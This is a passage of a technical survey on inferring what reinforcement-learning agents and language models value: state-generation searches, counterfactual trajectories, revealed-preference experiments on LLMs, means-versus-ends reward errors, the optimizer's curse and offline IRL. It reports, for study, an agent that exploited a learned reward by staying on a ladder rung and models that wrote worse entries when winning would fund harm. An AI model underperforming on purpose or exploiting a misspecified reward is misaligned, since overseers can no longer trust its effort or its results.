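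Without a generator, the search produced meaningless pictures that the agent's network rated highly. To check whether the agent interpreted generated frames correctly, the researchers made it play while seeing only generated copies of the real frames. In Pong, it scored 14 with the improved generator, the same as with real frames. With an ordinary generator, which tends to lose the tiny ball, it scored −8. In Q*bert, the score fell from 64 to 31 even with the improved generator, so the agent's reactions to generated frames are less reliable in that game.

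Rupprecht and colleagues tried the method on 50 Atari games and a driving simulator. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must surface for air. They searched for states in which the agent valued a particular action highly. Whichever action they picked, many of the resulting frames showed an almost empty oxygen meter. Surfacing is the only sensible action in such a state, so they suspected that the agent hadn't learned to surface when oxygen was low. When they let it play, it died mainly from suffocation.

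In the driving simulator, the researchers trained a car among pedestrians who crossed the road carefully, then searched for states that the car gave a low value. The generated images contained red lights and other cars, but never a person about to be hit. When the researchers added pedestrians who stepped into the road while looking at their phones, the car ran them over. The images alone would have been weaker evidence, because the generator had also learned from a world without such accidents and may have been unable to produce an image of one.

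About 73% of the generated frames were new, in that more than a fifth of their pixels differed noticeably from the closest training frame. But a new frame may show a situation the game can never produce, and a generator trained on ten rooms would have no data on what an eleventh looks like.

This method also requires a value estimate that the policy uses. A Q-network policy selects actions using its value estimates, so they are a good guide to its choices. Other training methods use a separate value network that the finished policy doesn't use, and a policy trained by imitation may not have one.

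### Starting the policy in unfamiliar states

An investigator who can't look inside a policy can still put the agent in a new situation and watch what it does. In a simulator, the simplest way is to change the starting state, but the agent could never reach many of the possible states, such as being inside a wall. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, avoid this by running the original policy, pausing it at a random moment and letting a second policy steer the agent to a part of the environment it rarely visits. The original policy then takes over again, and a video shows what the agent does.

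They tested whether such videos help people predict an agent's behaviour. The agent moved through a grid of four connected rooms and had learned to reach a goal from one of them, but it usually failed when it started in another. Online participants watched ten videos and then answered ten questions. Some saw random runs from the usual room, some saw runs containing moments when the agent was most certain of its action, and the rest saw runs from unfamiliar states. One task was to pick out the agent's real behaviour in an unfamiliar room from three videos, and the other was to predict whether it would reach the goal from a given state.

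| Videos shown | Picked the real behaviour | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 63% |
| Most certain moments | 15% | 64% |
| Unfamiliar states | 36% | 69% |

The difference in the first task was statistically significant, although each group had only ten people. The differences in the second task were not significant. Even the 36% is barely better than the 33% expected from guessing. The other two groups did much worse than guessing, probably because they had mostly seen the agent succeed, and one of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeds. The new videos may therefore have corrected a false assumption without giving people a good understanding of the agent.

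Frost and colleagues wrote the steering policy by hand, which is feasible only in a simple grid. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025) describes a more recent method, in which an agent seeks out unfamiliar states by itself during training. It repeatedly picks the state in its memory that is least like the others and practises getting there. In other research, people label generated scenarios instead of only watching what the agent does in them.

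Leading an agent to a state works only if the agent can get there, which rules out states behind a locked door. However, Frost and colleagues expect their videos to stay informative if someone later removes a wall, as long as the agent perceives the changed environment in much the same way.

### Reaching a state without preferring it

Watching where a policy ends up can give the wrong idea of what it prefers. Counting arrivals would suggest that Rogers's wasp prefers the syrup trap to anywhere else, but the wasp flies in for the sugar and doesn't know that it won't get out.

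The limits Rogers adds to an explanation include how far ahead the agent can plan, what it can perceive, and what it wrongly believes. "The wasp wants sugar and doesn't recognise traps" predicts the flight into the trap just as well as "the wasp wants to be in the trap". Similarly, if a weak chess player loses most games, "wants to lose" predicts the results better than "wants to win" until we add that the player looks only two moves ahead.

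Limits can also make an agent avoid something it would like. Suppose an animal can't tell sweet berries from poisonous ones, and a sweet berry is worth 2 to it while a poisonous one is worth −100. It does best to avoid both kinds if more than one berry in 51 is poisonous. An observer who can tell them apart sees it refuse sweet berries and may wrongly conclude that it dislikes them.

However, with enough false beliefs, any goal can fit any behaviour. For example, the explanation that the robot seeks the window but thinks the dock is the window fits all ten recordings. We should therefore treat an explanation as less simple for each limit it adds, and it helps to have separate evidence for the limit. For instance, we could check whether wasps that have escaped from a trap fly into the next one.

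Even a deliberate choice doesn't reveal an agent's beliefs and values separately. Suppose the robot turns down a dock worth 10 and enters an unfamiliar corridor. It may be 90% sure of finding something there worth at least 11.1, or only 10% sure of finding something worth at least 100. An investigator can ask a language model about its beliefs. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely it thinks each possibility is and what it would decide, then look for the utilities that best explain its decisions given those probabilities. This works only if the model's decisions are based on the probabilities it states.

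### Making the policy choose

A more direct test puts the policy between two attractive states, so that going to one delays or rules out the other. If the robot makes a detour to reach a state, that is evidence that it values the state, because it gives up some of the reward it could have had elsewhere. We learn little when it passes through a state that was already on its way, since it gives up nothing to do so. A robot that makes detours both to docks and to bright windows probably values both. Neither "seeks the dock" nor "seeks bright light" would predict both kinds of detour.

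By changing the distances, the engineers can also measure how much more the robot values one of them. Suppose the window is three steps away, and they move the dock further and further off until the robot starts choosing the window. If it switches when the dock is eight steps away, the two options are about equally good at that point:

0.9³ V(window) = 0.9⁸ V(dock).

The window is then worth 0.59 times as much as the dock, or 5.9 if the dock is worth 10. This depends on the discount factor, and if γ is really 0.99, the window is worth 9.5. The ranking is more reliable than the ratio, since a robot that chooses the dock at equal distances prefers it for any γ. The engineers should also swap the two sides, in case the robot just tends to turn left.

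Someone has to build the situation for such a test, and the robot has to understand which options it is being offered. The eleventh room alone has 400 tiles, which would make 79,800 pairs to compare.

### Asking a language model

Offering choices to a language model is much easier, because a sentence is enough to describe a state, even one that nobody could create. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 such descriptions, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair several times, with the descriptions in both orders.

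To turn the answers into values, they assumed that the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The model then picks x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model picks the better outcome 76% of the time. Asking about all 124,750 pairs would have been expensive, so an algorithm chose the pairs that were likely to be most informative.

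A single set of utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues also predicted the utilities from the models' internal activations, which is close to reading a value estimate from a Q-network. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

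Some of the inferred preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. But the question doesn't specify that choosing one group means letting the other die. A model could interpret it as a question about which of two pieces of news is better, and its answer would then also depend on what it expects to happen anyway.

The answer format also matters, because a forced choice produces a ranking even where the model has hardly any preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. When models could answer the abstract questions neutrally, their answers matched their forced choices in the scenarios much better, because weak preferences were excluded. When they could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many consistently answered "depends" or "equal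 preference", and the correlation between the two sets of answers fell to around zero or below.

Random mistakes make it harder to tell how strong a preference is. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the Boltzmann model with lapses, in which the language model picks an option at random. Suppose a language model chooses A over B 90% of the time. With β = 1 and no lapses, A is worth 2.2 more than B and gets 9 times as much preference weight. If 10% of its answers are lapses, the difference is 2.8 and A gets 17 times the weight. If 20% are lapses, the language model must choose A whenever it doesn't lapse, so there is no upper limit on the difference.

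### When there is no single ranking

These methods assume that one ranking underlies the choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven models with downloadable weights. The models repeatedly compared 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, 50 cities by population, and 50 isotopes by half-life. If a model has one ranking plus noise of the same kind for every item, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often, and by larger margins, than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same.

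This result doesn't rule out every model with a single ranking, because a model that lets the noise differ between outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues' does, can also break the rule. But such a model can't produce a true cycle, and Chawla and colleagues found some. In one, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

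Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. The number of rankings varied a lot. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five for the dilemmas. The last figure is uncertain because the method became less accurate with five rankings in tests on artificial data.

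Switching between rankings is a problem for preference weights. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the time it prefers A to B, and it prefers B to C and C to A just as often. The single set of values that best fits these choices gives all three states the same weight, although the model has a clear favourite every time it answers.

Chawla and colleagues tested no models with more than 35 billion parameters, which may partly explain why their cycle rates are higher than the low rates that Mazeika and colleagues report. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including much more capable ones, and also found fewer cycles as capability increased.

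### Choices with consequences

Wang and colleagues had each model carry out whichever task it chose. This is closer to placing the robot at a fork, because the choice determines what the model does next. In one experiment, each model made 900 choices between questions to answer. Nearly all the models most preferred questions that invited the kind of text they write when they can choose any topic, and strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The gap between the most and least popular types of question was usually large enough for a model to choose the more popular one about 97% of the time.

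Several models also strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position. Wang and colleagues estimated this bias separately and removed it from their scores. Without this correction, an investigator could easily mistake a habit of answering "A" for a preference.

A preference measured in one setting may have no influence in another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman measured how seven models ranked outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Other language models judged the entries without knowing the prize.

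If the prizes had motivated the models, the models should have written better texts when the prize was an outcome they ranked highly. But the judges preferred those texts only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. When the models were urged to make an effort, they produced the better text 76.8% of the time, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they were capable of doing better.

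Disbelief in the sponsor can't fully explain why the models ignored the prizes, because they wrote worse texts when the prize would fund something harmful. Those texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts written without a stated cause. Preferences between described outcomes may still help predict similar choices, but using them as weights to predict how a model will behave in other tasks requires separate evidence.

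### Preferring a state without having it as a goal

Even a preference that guides behaviour may be for something the agent wants only as a means. The robot may prefer a corridor to a rug because the corridor leads to the dock. In the terms used here, the corridor has a high value but no reward.

Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, illustrates what can go wrong when somebody confuses the two. The example comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, and has three states:

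- The common state gives a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and then enters the instrumental state.
- The instrumental state gives −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal state.
- The terminal state gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state.

If ε is 0.01 and M is 1,000, the best policy always moves on. Each loop takes about 102 steps and earns 999, or 9.8 per step. In this example, Marklund and colleagues measure value by how much more an agent can expect to earn from one state than from another. The instrumental state is worth about 979 more than the common state, and the terminal state about 990 more. The instrumental state is therefore almost as valuable as the terminal state, although it has the lowest reward of the three.

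Any measurement of preference would put the instrumental state near the top. If we rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and weight them with β = 1 and equal base weights, the instrumental and terminal states each get about 42% of the weight. These weights are reasonable for predicting where the agent will go, but they don't measure reward.

A new agent trained on a reward of 50 for the instrumental state will stay there forever. Staying earns it 50 per step under the mistaken reward, while moving on earns only about 10.3 because it would spend nearly all its time in the common state. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, a mistaken reward that is about 99% true reward and 1% value is enough to keep the agent there. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

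They expect the problem to be severe in other environments where the agent can't visit the most rewarding states often but can stay in states with high value and low reward. They point to an agent that learned to play Montezuma's Revenge from a reward based on human judgements. The player has to cross a ladder to get a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

Such errors come about because people judge a short clip partly by what they expect to happen next, while the standard way of learning rewards assumes that they judge only what the clip shows. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, and the comparisons link all the states, the standard method learns the value function and treats it as the reward. An alternative is to score each clip by

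r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁) + V(s_T),

where s_T is the last state, and to learn r and V together. The reward can then be low in a state that people like only because of where it leads.

The engineers could also remove the dock and see whether the robot still goes to the corridor. If it stops going there once it has had time to detect the change, it probably went there only to reach the dock.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models. They described 20 situations, each with two starting states and two possible final states. In one, the first starting state leads to the good final state 70% of the time and the second does so 20% of the time. If the good final state has a reward of 1 and the bad one 0, the starting states should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities followed this pattern more closely, but the effect disappeared when the probabilities were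 unrealistic. A model may therefore value a high-utility outcome only as a means.

### Separating intentions from outcomes

Time spent in a state can be just as misleading. Wantlin and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a six-hour flight to attend a three-hour wedding, but doesn't enjoy flying twice as much as weddings. Their method, contrastive inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), assumes that the person is trying to reach some goal state g and calculates how likely each goal is given the trajectory τ:

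p(g | τ) ∝ p(g) exp( Σ r_g(s, a) ) / Z_g.

Here p(g) is the probability of the goal before seeing the trajectory, and the sum is the reward the trajectory collects if g is the goal. Z_g is the Z of maximum entropy IRL for an agent with goal g, and it is large for goals that are easy to reach. Suppose the robot's trajectory earns the same reward under the goals "be in the hallway" and "be at the dock", but Z_g is 20 for the hallway and 5 for the dock. If both goals were equally likely at first, the dock is now four times as likely as the hallway. Almost any trajectory passes through the hallway, so finding the robot there is only weak evidence that the hallway is its goal.

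Z_g is hard to calculate, so CIRL trains a neural network to infer goals without it. An agent practises reaching many goals, and the network learns to predict the goal from each attempt. The hallway appears in attempts at many goals, so the network learns not to treat it as a sign of any particular one. When someone demonstrates a task, the network predicts the goal and the agent heads for it.

Wantlin and colleagues prove that CIRL is consistent, meaning that it infers the correct distribution over goals if its assumptions hold. The demonstrator must pursue a goal from the family that the agent practises and must follow the maximum entropy model. The agent must have learned to pursue those goals optimally, and the network must be able to represent the correct distribution.

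They also prove that an earlier method, forward-backward representations, can fail because it infers rewards from how often the demonstrator visits each state. In their counterexample, an agent starts in state 1 and can either stay or try to move to state 2, which works half the time. Once in state 2, it stays there. With γ = 0.5, an agent that always tries to move still has two thirds of its discounted visits in state 1. The method therefore assigns state 1 the higher reward and produces an agent that never leaves. This happens only if γ is below 2/3, which means the agent discounts the future very heavily. With γ = 0.9, state 1 has only 18% of the visits and the method gets the right answer. If state 2 took longer to reach, the method would make the same mistake at higher values of γ.

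Wantlin and colleagues compared the imitator's reward with the demonstrator's on Reacher (a two-jointed arm), Pusher (an arm that moves an object) and Ant, with 2,000 demonstration goals. CIRL did better than forward-backward representations on all three. It also beat a simple method that copies the demonstrator's action in the most similar recorded state, which scored less than 20% on the harder tasks. After the researchers expanded the goals to include height and speed, CIRL could also imitate Ants trained to run or jump instead of to reach a place.

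The comparison probably favoured CIRL. The demonstrators in the main tests came from a closely related algorithm that also pursues goal states. The earlier method normally learns from an existing dataset, which it didn't have here. In these three environments the demonstrator can stop at its goal, so taking the last recorded state as the goal worked well too. That would fail for a jumping Ant, which ends back on the ground.

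CIRL would probably also infer the wrong goal for the wasp. An agent that practised fetching syrup would learn to stay out of traps, so few of its attempts would end in one. If the network were then shown a trapped wasp, it would be likely to infer that the trap was the goal. To avoid this, the agent would have to practise with the wasp's senses and ignorance of traps.

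## Why do errors concentrate in the states that get the most weight?

An investigator who measures a policy's preferences gets estimates of value that contain errors. These errors don't average out when the estimates are used as weights, because an overestimated state gets more weight than it should. The states with the most weight therefore tend to be the ones with the worst overestimates.

### Choosing the highest estimate

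Suppose ten states are equally valuable, and the investigator's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero. The highest of the ten estimates is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations too high. With 100 states the figure is about 2.5, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. Considering more states makes the top of the ranking less reliable because there are more chances for a large error.

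Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, describe this problem in decision analysis. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if all the estimates are unbiased. This expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, since a state can then rank first because its true value is higher. Smith and Winkler confirm this pattern in a 2007 correction to their simulation results.

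*Sampling with Costs* (2015) works out what to expect from the item with the largest measured value when the measurements are noisy. If the true values of 1,000 states and the errors in their estimates both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 4.6 above the average. That state's true value is only about 2.3 above the average, so half of its apparent advantage is error.

An investigator can rank the states correctly and still get the weights wrong, because preference weights depend on the size of the estimates as well as their order. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes between choosing the wrong treatment and overestimating the chosen one. Choosing the best treatment reduces the regret to zero, but its estimate may still be too high. Both mistakes affect preference weights.

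### How exponential weights magnify an error

If each state's weight is proportional to exp(βV), an error of e in a state's estimated value multiplies its weight by exp(βe) before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. In the example with four states worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, with β = 1, the state worth 0 should get about 3% of the weight, but it gets about 64% if its estimate is 4 too high.

This error reverses the comparison between the two explanations. Without it, explanation B, which is right only in the state worth 3, leads explanation A by 64% to 36%. With it, A leads by 76% to 24%, although the robot and both explanations are the same.

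Underestimating the state by the same amount would hardly matter, since it would reduce the state's weight from 3% to 0.06%. Underestimating the best state by 4 would change the result a lot, but most states aren't near the top. For a typical state, an overestimate can therefore change the result much more than an underestimate.

The effective number of states shows how concentrated the weights are:

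effective number = 1 / Σ w(s)².

The effective number of states equals the actual number if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single state has all the weight. For the four states, it is 4 with β = 0, 3.1 with β = 0.5, 2.1 with β = 1 and 1.3 with β = 2. It doesn't measure whether the weight is on the right states, because in the example with β = 1 it is 2.1 both before and after the error.

Suppose 1,000 states have the same true value, and their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. All the differences between the estimates then come from error.

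| | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of states | 1,000 | about 390 | about 50 | about 11 |
| Average overestimate, weighted by w | 0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

With β = 3, a test that seems to cover 1,000 states depends mostly on about a dozen, which get their high weight only because of their errors. For small β, the weighted overestimate is close to β times the variance of the errors, so doubling the size of the errors roughly quadruples it.

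Errors are usually larger where data are scarce. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 states resemble the recordings and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the other ten are unfamiliar and have errors with a standard deviation of 1. One of the ten then has the highest estimate about 99% of the time. With β = 1, the ten states get only about 1.6% of the weight on average, because there are so few of them. With β = 5, they get most of the weight more often than not. A moderate β therefore gives some protection against these errors, but also makes less use of the policy's preferences.

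### How an error spreads to other states

Errors in values learned from a fixed dataset are not independent, unlike the errors considered so far. A common way to learn Q(s, a) is to add the immediate reward to the discounted value of the policy's preferred action in the next state. If the dataset doesn't contain that action, a neural network extrapolates its value. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

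They show that the error follows a recursion much like the one for value itself. If rewards depend only on the state, the overestimate e of an action's value is

e(s, a) = γ Σ [P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] V̂(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) e(s′, π(s′)).

P̂ is the transition probability estimated from the dataset, V̂ is the estimated value, and π(s′) is the policy's action in the next state. The term with P̂ − P is the error from being wrong about where the action leads. Suppose a door opens one time in ten, but its estimated probability of opening is one half. If the room behind it is worth 10 and staying outside is worth 0, the estimated value of trying the door is 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6 too high.

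The rest of the formula passes errors in the values of later states back to earlier ones, including states in the recordings. Suppose the household robot has never visited a certain tile, and the network gives that tile a value of 20 when its true value is 0. The tile before it then appears to be worth 18, and a tile five steps away 11.8. The robot's dock gives a reward of 1 per step and is worth 10. If the unvisited tile is within seven steps of the dock, the calculated policy sends the robot from the dock to that tile.

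We could detect this mistake from the recordings. They show the robot staying on its dock, so the optimality inequality rules out a value of 20 so close by. But the inequality gets looser with distance, so a similar error thirty steps away would be consistent with the recordings.

Extrapolation errors can be positive or negative, but a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate favors actions with positive errors. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows this by measuring the size of actions as a share of the largest possible. In recordings of the simulated robot Hopper, actions averaged 0.62, but the actions with the highest estimated value averaged 0.95. In three other datasets, recorded actions averaged between 0.81 and 0.84, and the actions with the highest estimated value averaged 0.98 or 0.99.

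According to the paper, the outputs of common neural networks continue in a straight line beyond their data. If the estimated value is rising at the edge of the data, it keeps rising until it reaches the limit of what the robot can do. This error affects a whole region at once, so averaging over more states from the region wouldn't reduce it.

### Why a fixed dataset doesn't correct the error

If an agent that is still learning from its environment overestimates an unfamiliar action, it can try the action, get less reward than expected and lower the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the error may even help by encouraging exploration. An agent learning from a fixed dataset can't try the action, so the overestimate remains.

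They tested this on Hopper with a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. In one experiment, two agents learned from the same data with the same algorithm, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other agent did much worse in every trial. In another, an agent learned from a million steps by a trained expert. It soon began choosing actions the expert hadn't taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

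Giving some recorded steps more weight doesn't solve the problem because, as Kim and Lee (2026) note in *Frictional Q-Learning*, no reweighting can reconstruct a state-action pair missing from the data. They also report that, for methods that stay close to the data, the theoretical upper bound on extrapolation error grows with 1/(1 − γ)². Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this bound 100 times as large, so it is too loose to constrain the error much for patient agents.

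Fujimoto and colleagues address this by restricting the policy to actions that resemble those in the dataset. They prove that this can eliminate extrapolation error in a deterministic environment with finitely many states. Their analysis also implies that a dataset allows accurate value estimates for only some policies. The household robot's engineers can evaluate a candidate goal only if its policy stays on recorded tiles, which rules out any goal whose policy heads for the eleventh room.

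An investigator who can query the robot can at least check the highly weighted states. Surprising behavior there may come from a bad estimate or from a real change of goal in unfamiliar surroundings.

### Errors in visits and in models of the environment

Weighting states by how often a policy would visit them has the same problem. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares two ways to train a clone of an expert. A clone that learns only from the expert's recordings may make a mistake, reach a state the expert never visited, and keep making mistakes there. If it errs in ε = 1% of familiar states, the best possible bound on its mistakes over H = 100 steps is about H²ε = 100, so it could be wrong at every step. If it can also run its own policy and get the correct actions for the states it reaches, the bound is about Hε = 1.

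Another option is to give recorded runs importance weights, as guided cost learning does with its samples, so that they resemble runs of a different policy. Suppose the recorded policy chooses between two actions at random, while the policy of interest goes left 90% of the time. Each left turn multiplies a run's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each right turn by 0.2. After twenty choices, a run of only left turns has a weight of about 127,000, but only one recorded run in a million goes left every time. The formula for the effective number also applies to runs, and it shows that about 20,000 recorded runs are equivalent to one run of the policy itself. The tutorial warns that such estimates are often too variable to be useful.

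Many offline methods instead learn a model of the environment and simulate the policy in it. The simulated runs can reach states that the recordings missed, but the model can be wrong. If it predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, about 37% of its 100-step runs are correct throughout.

The model can also produce states that couldn't exist. If it was fitted to open floor, it may predict that driving north always moves the robot one tile north, even when there is a wall in the way. The simulated robot then ends up inside the wall, where there can be no data, but the reward network still assigns that state a number. If the state appears to be worth 5 and joins the four states worth 0 to 3, it gets 83% of the weight when β = 1, so the investigator would judge the robot's goal mainly by its behavior in an impossible state.

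In *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jarboui and Perchet (2021) address both problems with an early method. An offline algorithm can't run the current policy in the environment to count its visits, so they train a generator to produce the states the policy would reach and the actions it would take. They learn values with an existing algorithm that lowers its estimates for simulated steps and raises them for recorded ones. Deliberately lowering estimates where data are scarce is called conservatism, and later methods have made it central to offline IRL.

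### Four conservative methods

*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings of an expert and a larger, more varied set of lower quality. Its algorithm first trains several neural networks to predict the next state, and measures uncertainty by the largest variance any of them predicts. It gives extra weight to recorded steps with low uncertainty. The algorithm then alternates between improving a policy in the learned model and updating the reward. Each update raises the reward of expert steps and other steps with low uncertainty, and lowers the reward of the steps the policy takes in the model.

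If the policy has found an imaginary shortcut through a wall, the next update makes the shortcut less attractive. But if the uncertainty of one of the expert's own steps is above a chosen threshold, the algorithm gives that step a negative extra weight that exactly cancels the increase it would otherwise get. A recorded trip to an unusual place may therefore contribute nothing to the reward.

With 5,000 expert steps and 5,000 medium-quality steps, CLARE scored 4,889 on the half-cheetah and behavioural cloning scored 2,375. With 10,000 expert steps, CLARE scored 4,975 and cloning scored 242, both well below the expert data's score of 10,749. Yue and colleagues also found that performance improved as they made the threshold stricter, though the best setting depended on the task.

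Offline ML-IRL, which Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) present in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, learns a model of the environment as well as a reward. It measures the model's uncertainty and sets a fixed penalty U(s, a), separate from the reward, that is larger where the model is less certain. The policy maximises the penalised reward. The algorithm updates the reward as maximum entropy IRL does, but it takes the policy's visits from simulated runs in the learned model.

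Zeng and colleagues compared the methods using 5,000 expert demonstrations. The scores below are for the dataset that covered the expert's behaviour best:

| Task | Expert | Offline ML-IRL | CLARE | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,512 | 3,347 | 3,350 | 2,801 |
| Half-cheetah | 12,175 | 11,231 | 623 | 4,472 |
| Walker2d | 5,384 | 4,201 | 960 | 2,329 |

CLARE's score on the half-cheetah is much lower here than in its own paper. Zeng and colleagues attribute CLARE's weak results to the mixture of data. When expert steps are a small part of the dataset, CLARE learns to match the behaviour in the whole dataset instead of the expert's. Offline ML-IRL didn't always score highest. On Hopper with medium-quality data, it scored 2,453, less than both CLARE (3,015) and cloning (2,801).

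*SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) uses neither a model of the environment nor adversarial training. It trains a network to predict a vector of the state and action features the expert will encounter from a given point onward, discounting later ones. The reward is the length of this vector, so it is high where the expert often goes. To stop the network from overestimating unfamiliar states, the method adds random noise to recorded states and actions and trains the network to give the altered versions a lower reward. Versions further from the originals get lower targets.

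They then trained policies with existing offline algorithms, using either this learned reward or the true one. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert, one of the algorithms scored 110 on Hopper with either reward. On a task where a simulated hand hammers in a nail, the same algorithm scored 117 with the learned reward and 71 with the true one, while cloning scored 114. On a harder task, turning a tap with a robot gripper, training with the learned reward scored 52 and cloning scored 20.

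*BiCQL-ML* doesn't train a policy while it learns the reward. It alternates between estimating Q for the current reward and fitting the reward to Q. The Q step includes a penalty,

α [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where a is the recorded action, the sum is over all actions a′, and α sets the degree of caution. Reducing this penalty raises the value of the recorded action and lowers each action in proportion to its probability under the Boltzmann model. If the recorded action has a value of 7 and an untried one has a value of 12, the untried action gets over 99% of the downward push. If the untried action has a value of 2, it gets less than 1%. As in maximum entropy IRL, the correction is largest for the options that the current estimate most prefers.

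The reward step sets r(s, a) close to Q(s, a) − γ log Σ exp Q(s′, a′), which is the part of Q that doesn't come from the discounted value of the next state. With one expert run, BiCQL-ML beat cloning and two other imitation methods on three of four simulated robots. On the fourth, the half-cheetah, one of those methods, ValueDICE, did slightly better. With ten runs, BiCQL-ML was at least comparable to the best of them on every task. The paper also proves that the algorithm converges to a reward under which the expert is optimal, but the proof assumes that the demonstrations are informative enough to identify the reward, which an investigator can't assume for states the expert never visited.

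### What conservatism can hide

Lowering the estimates of poorly understood states makes sense for someone who wants a robot to copy an expert safely. If the estimate for an unfamiliar staircase is too low, the robot avoids the stairs and loses little, but if it is too high, the robot may fall down them. Low estimates are a problem for an investigator who wants to know what the original robot would do in unfamiliar states, because they remove those states from the analysis.

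Suppose the four states have estimated values of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and these happen to be correct. The state worth 3 is unfamiliar, so its estimate has a standard error of 2, while the others have a standard error of 0.5. A cautious investigator might subtract two standard errors from each estimate. Another option is to shrink each estimate towards the average of 1.5, by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. With β = 1, the weights are:

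| Estimated value | Standard error | No correction | Two standard errors subtracted | Shrunk towards the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3% | 8% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 22% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 24% | 61% | 39% |
| 3 | 2 | 64% | 8% | 37% |

Subtracting two standard errors leaves the robot's favourite state with only 8% of the weight, about the same as its least favourite. Anyone who saw only the final weights would conclude that the robot has little interest in its favourite state, but the weight is low because the investigator is uncertain.

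Shrinking treats an unfamiliar state as probably average instead of probably bad. Smith and Winkler correct estimates this way using hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as does a 2007 article that Gelman (2026) discusses in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*. Shrinking corrects the selection effect on average, but only if the investigator's assumptions about the spread of true values and errors are roughly right. If a network's estimates are all too high in one region, shrinking them towards an average that includes that region won't fix the problem. For investigating goals, shrinking still seems a better default than subtracting a safety margin, as long as the investigator reports the standard errors with the weights.

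A method can also leave a misleadingly high reward in place. In the three-room building, maximum entropy IRL strongly lowers the reward of room B when the candidate predicts 8.8 visits there and the robot makes none. If an Offline ML-IRL penalty makes B worth 5 less because the model is uncertain there, the candidate predicts only about 0.5 visits. With the penalty, the prediction nearly matches the robot's behavior, so the algorithm does little to lower B's reward. An investigator who reads the reward without the penalty would still see B as attractive.

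Azad and colleagues acknowledge that their correction, which adds noise to recorded states, works mainly near the demonstrations and doesn't prevent overestimates far from them. It would lower the reward for tiles beside the robot's usual route, but the reward in the eleventh room would still depend on how the network extrapolates. BiCQL-ML compares the actions available in recorded states, so its penalty doesn't directly affect states outside the dataset.

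### What imitation scores measure

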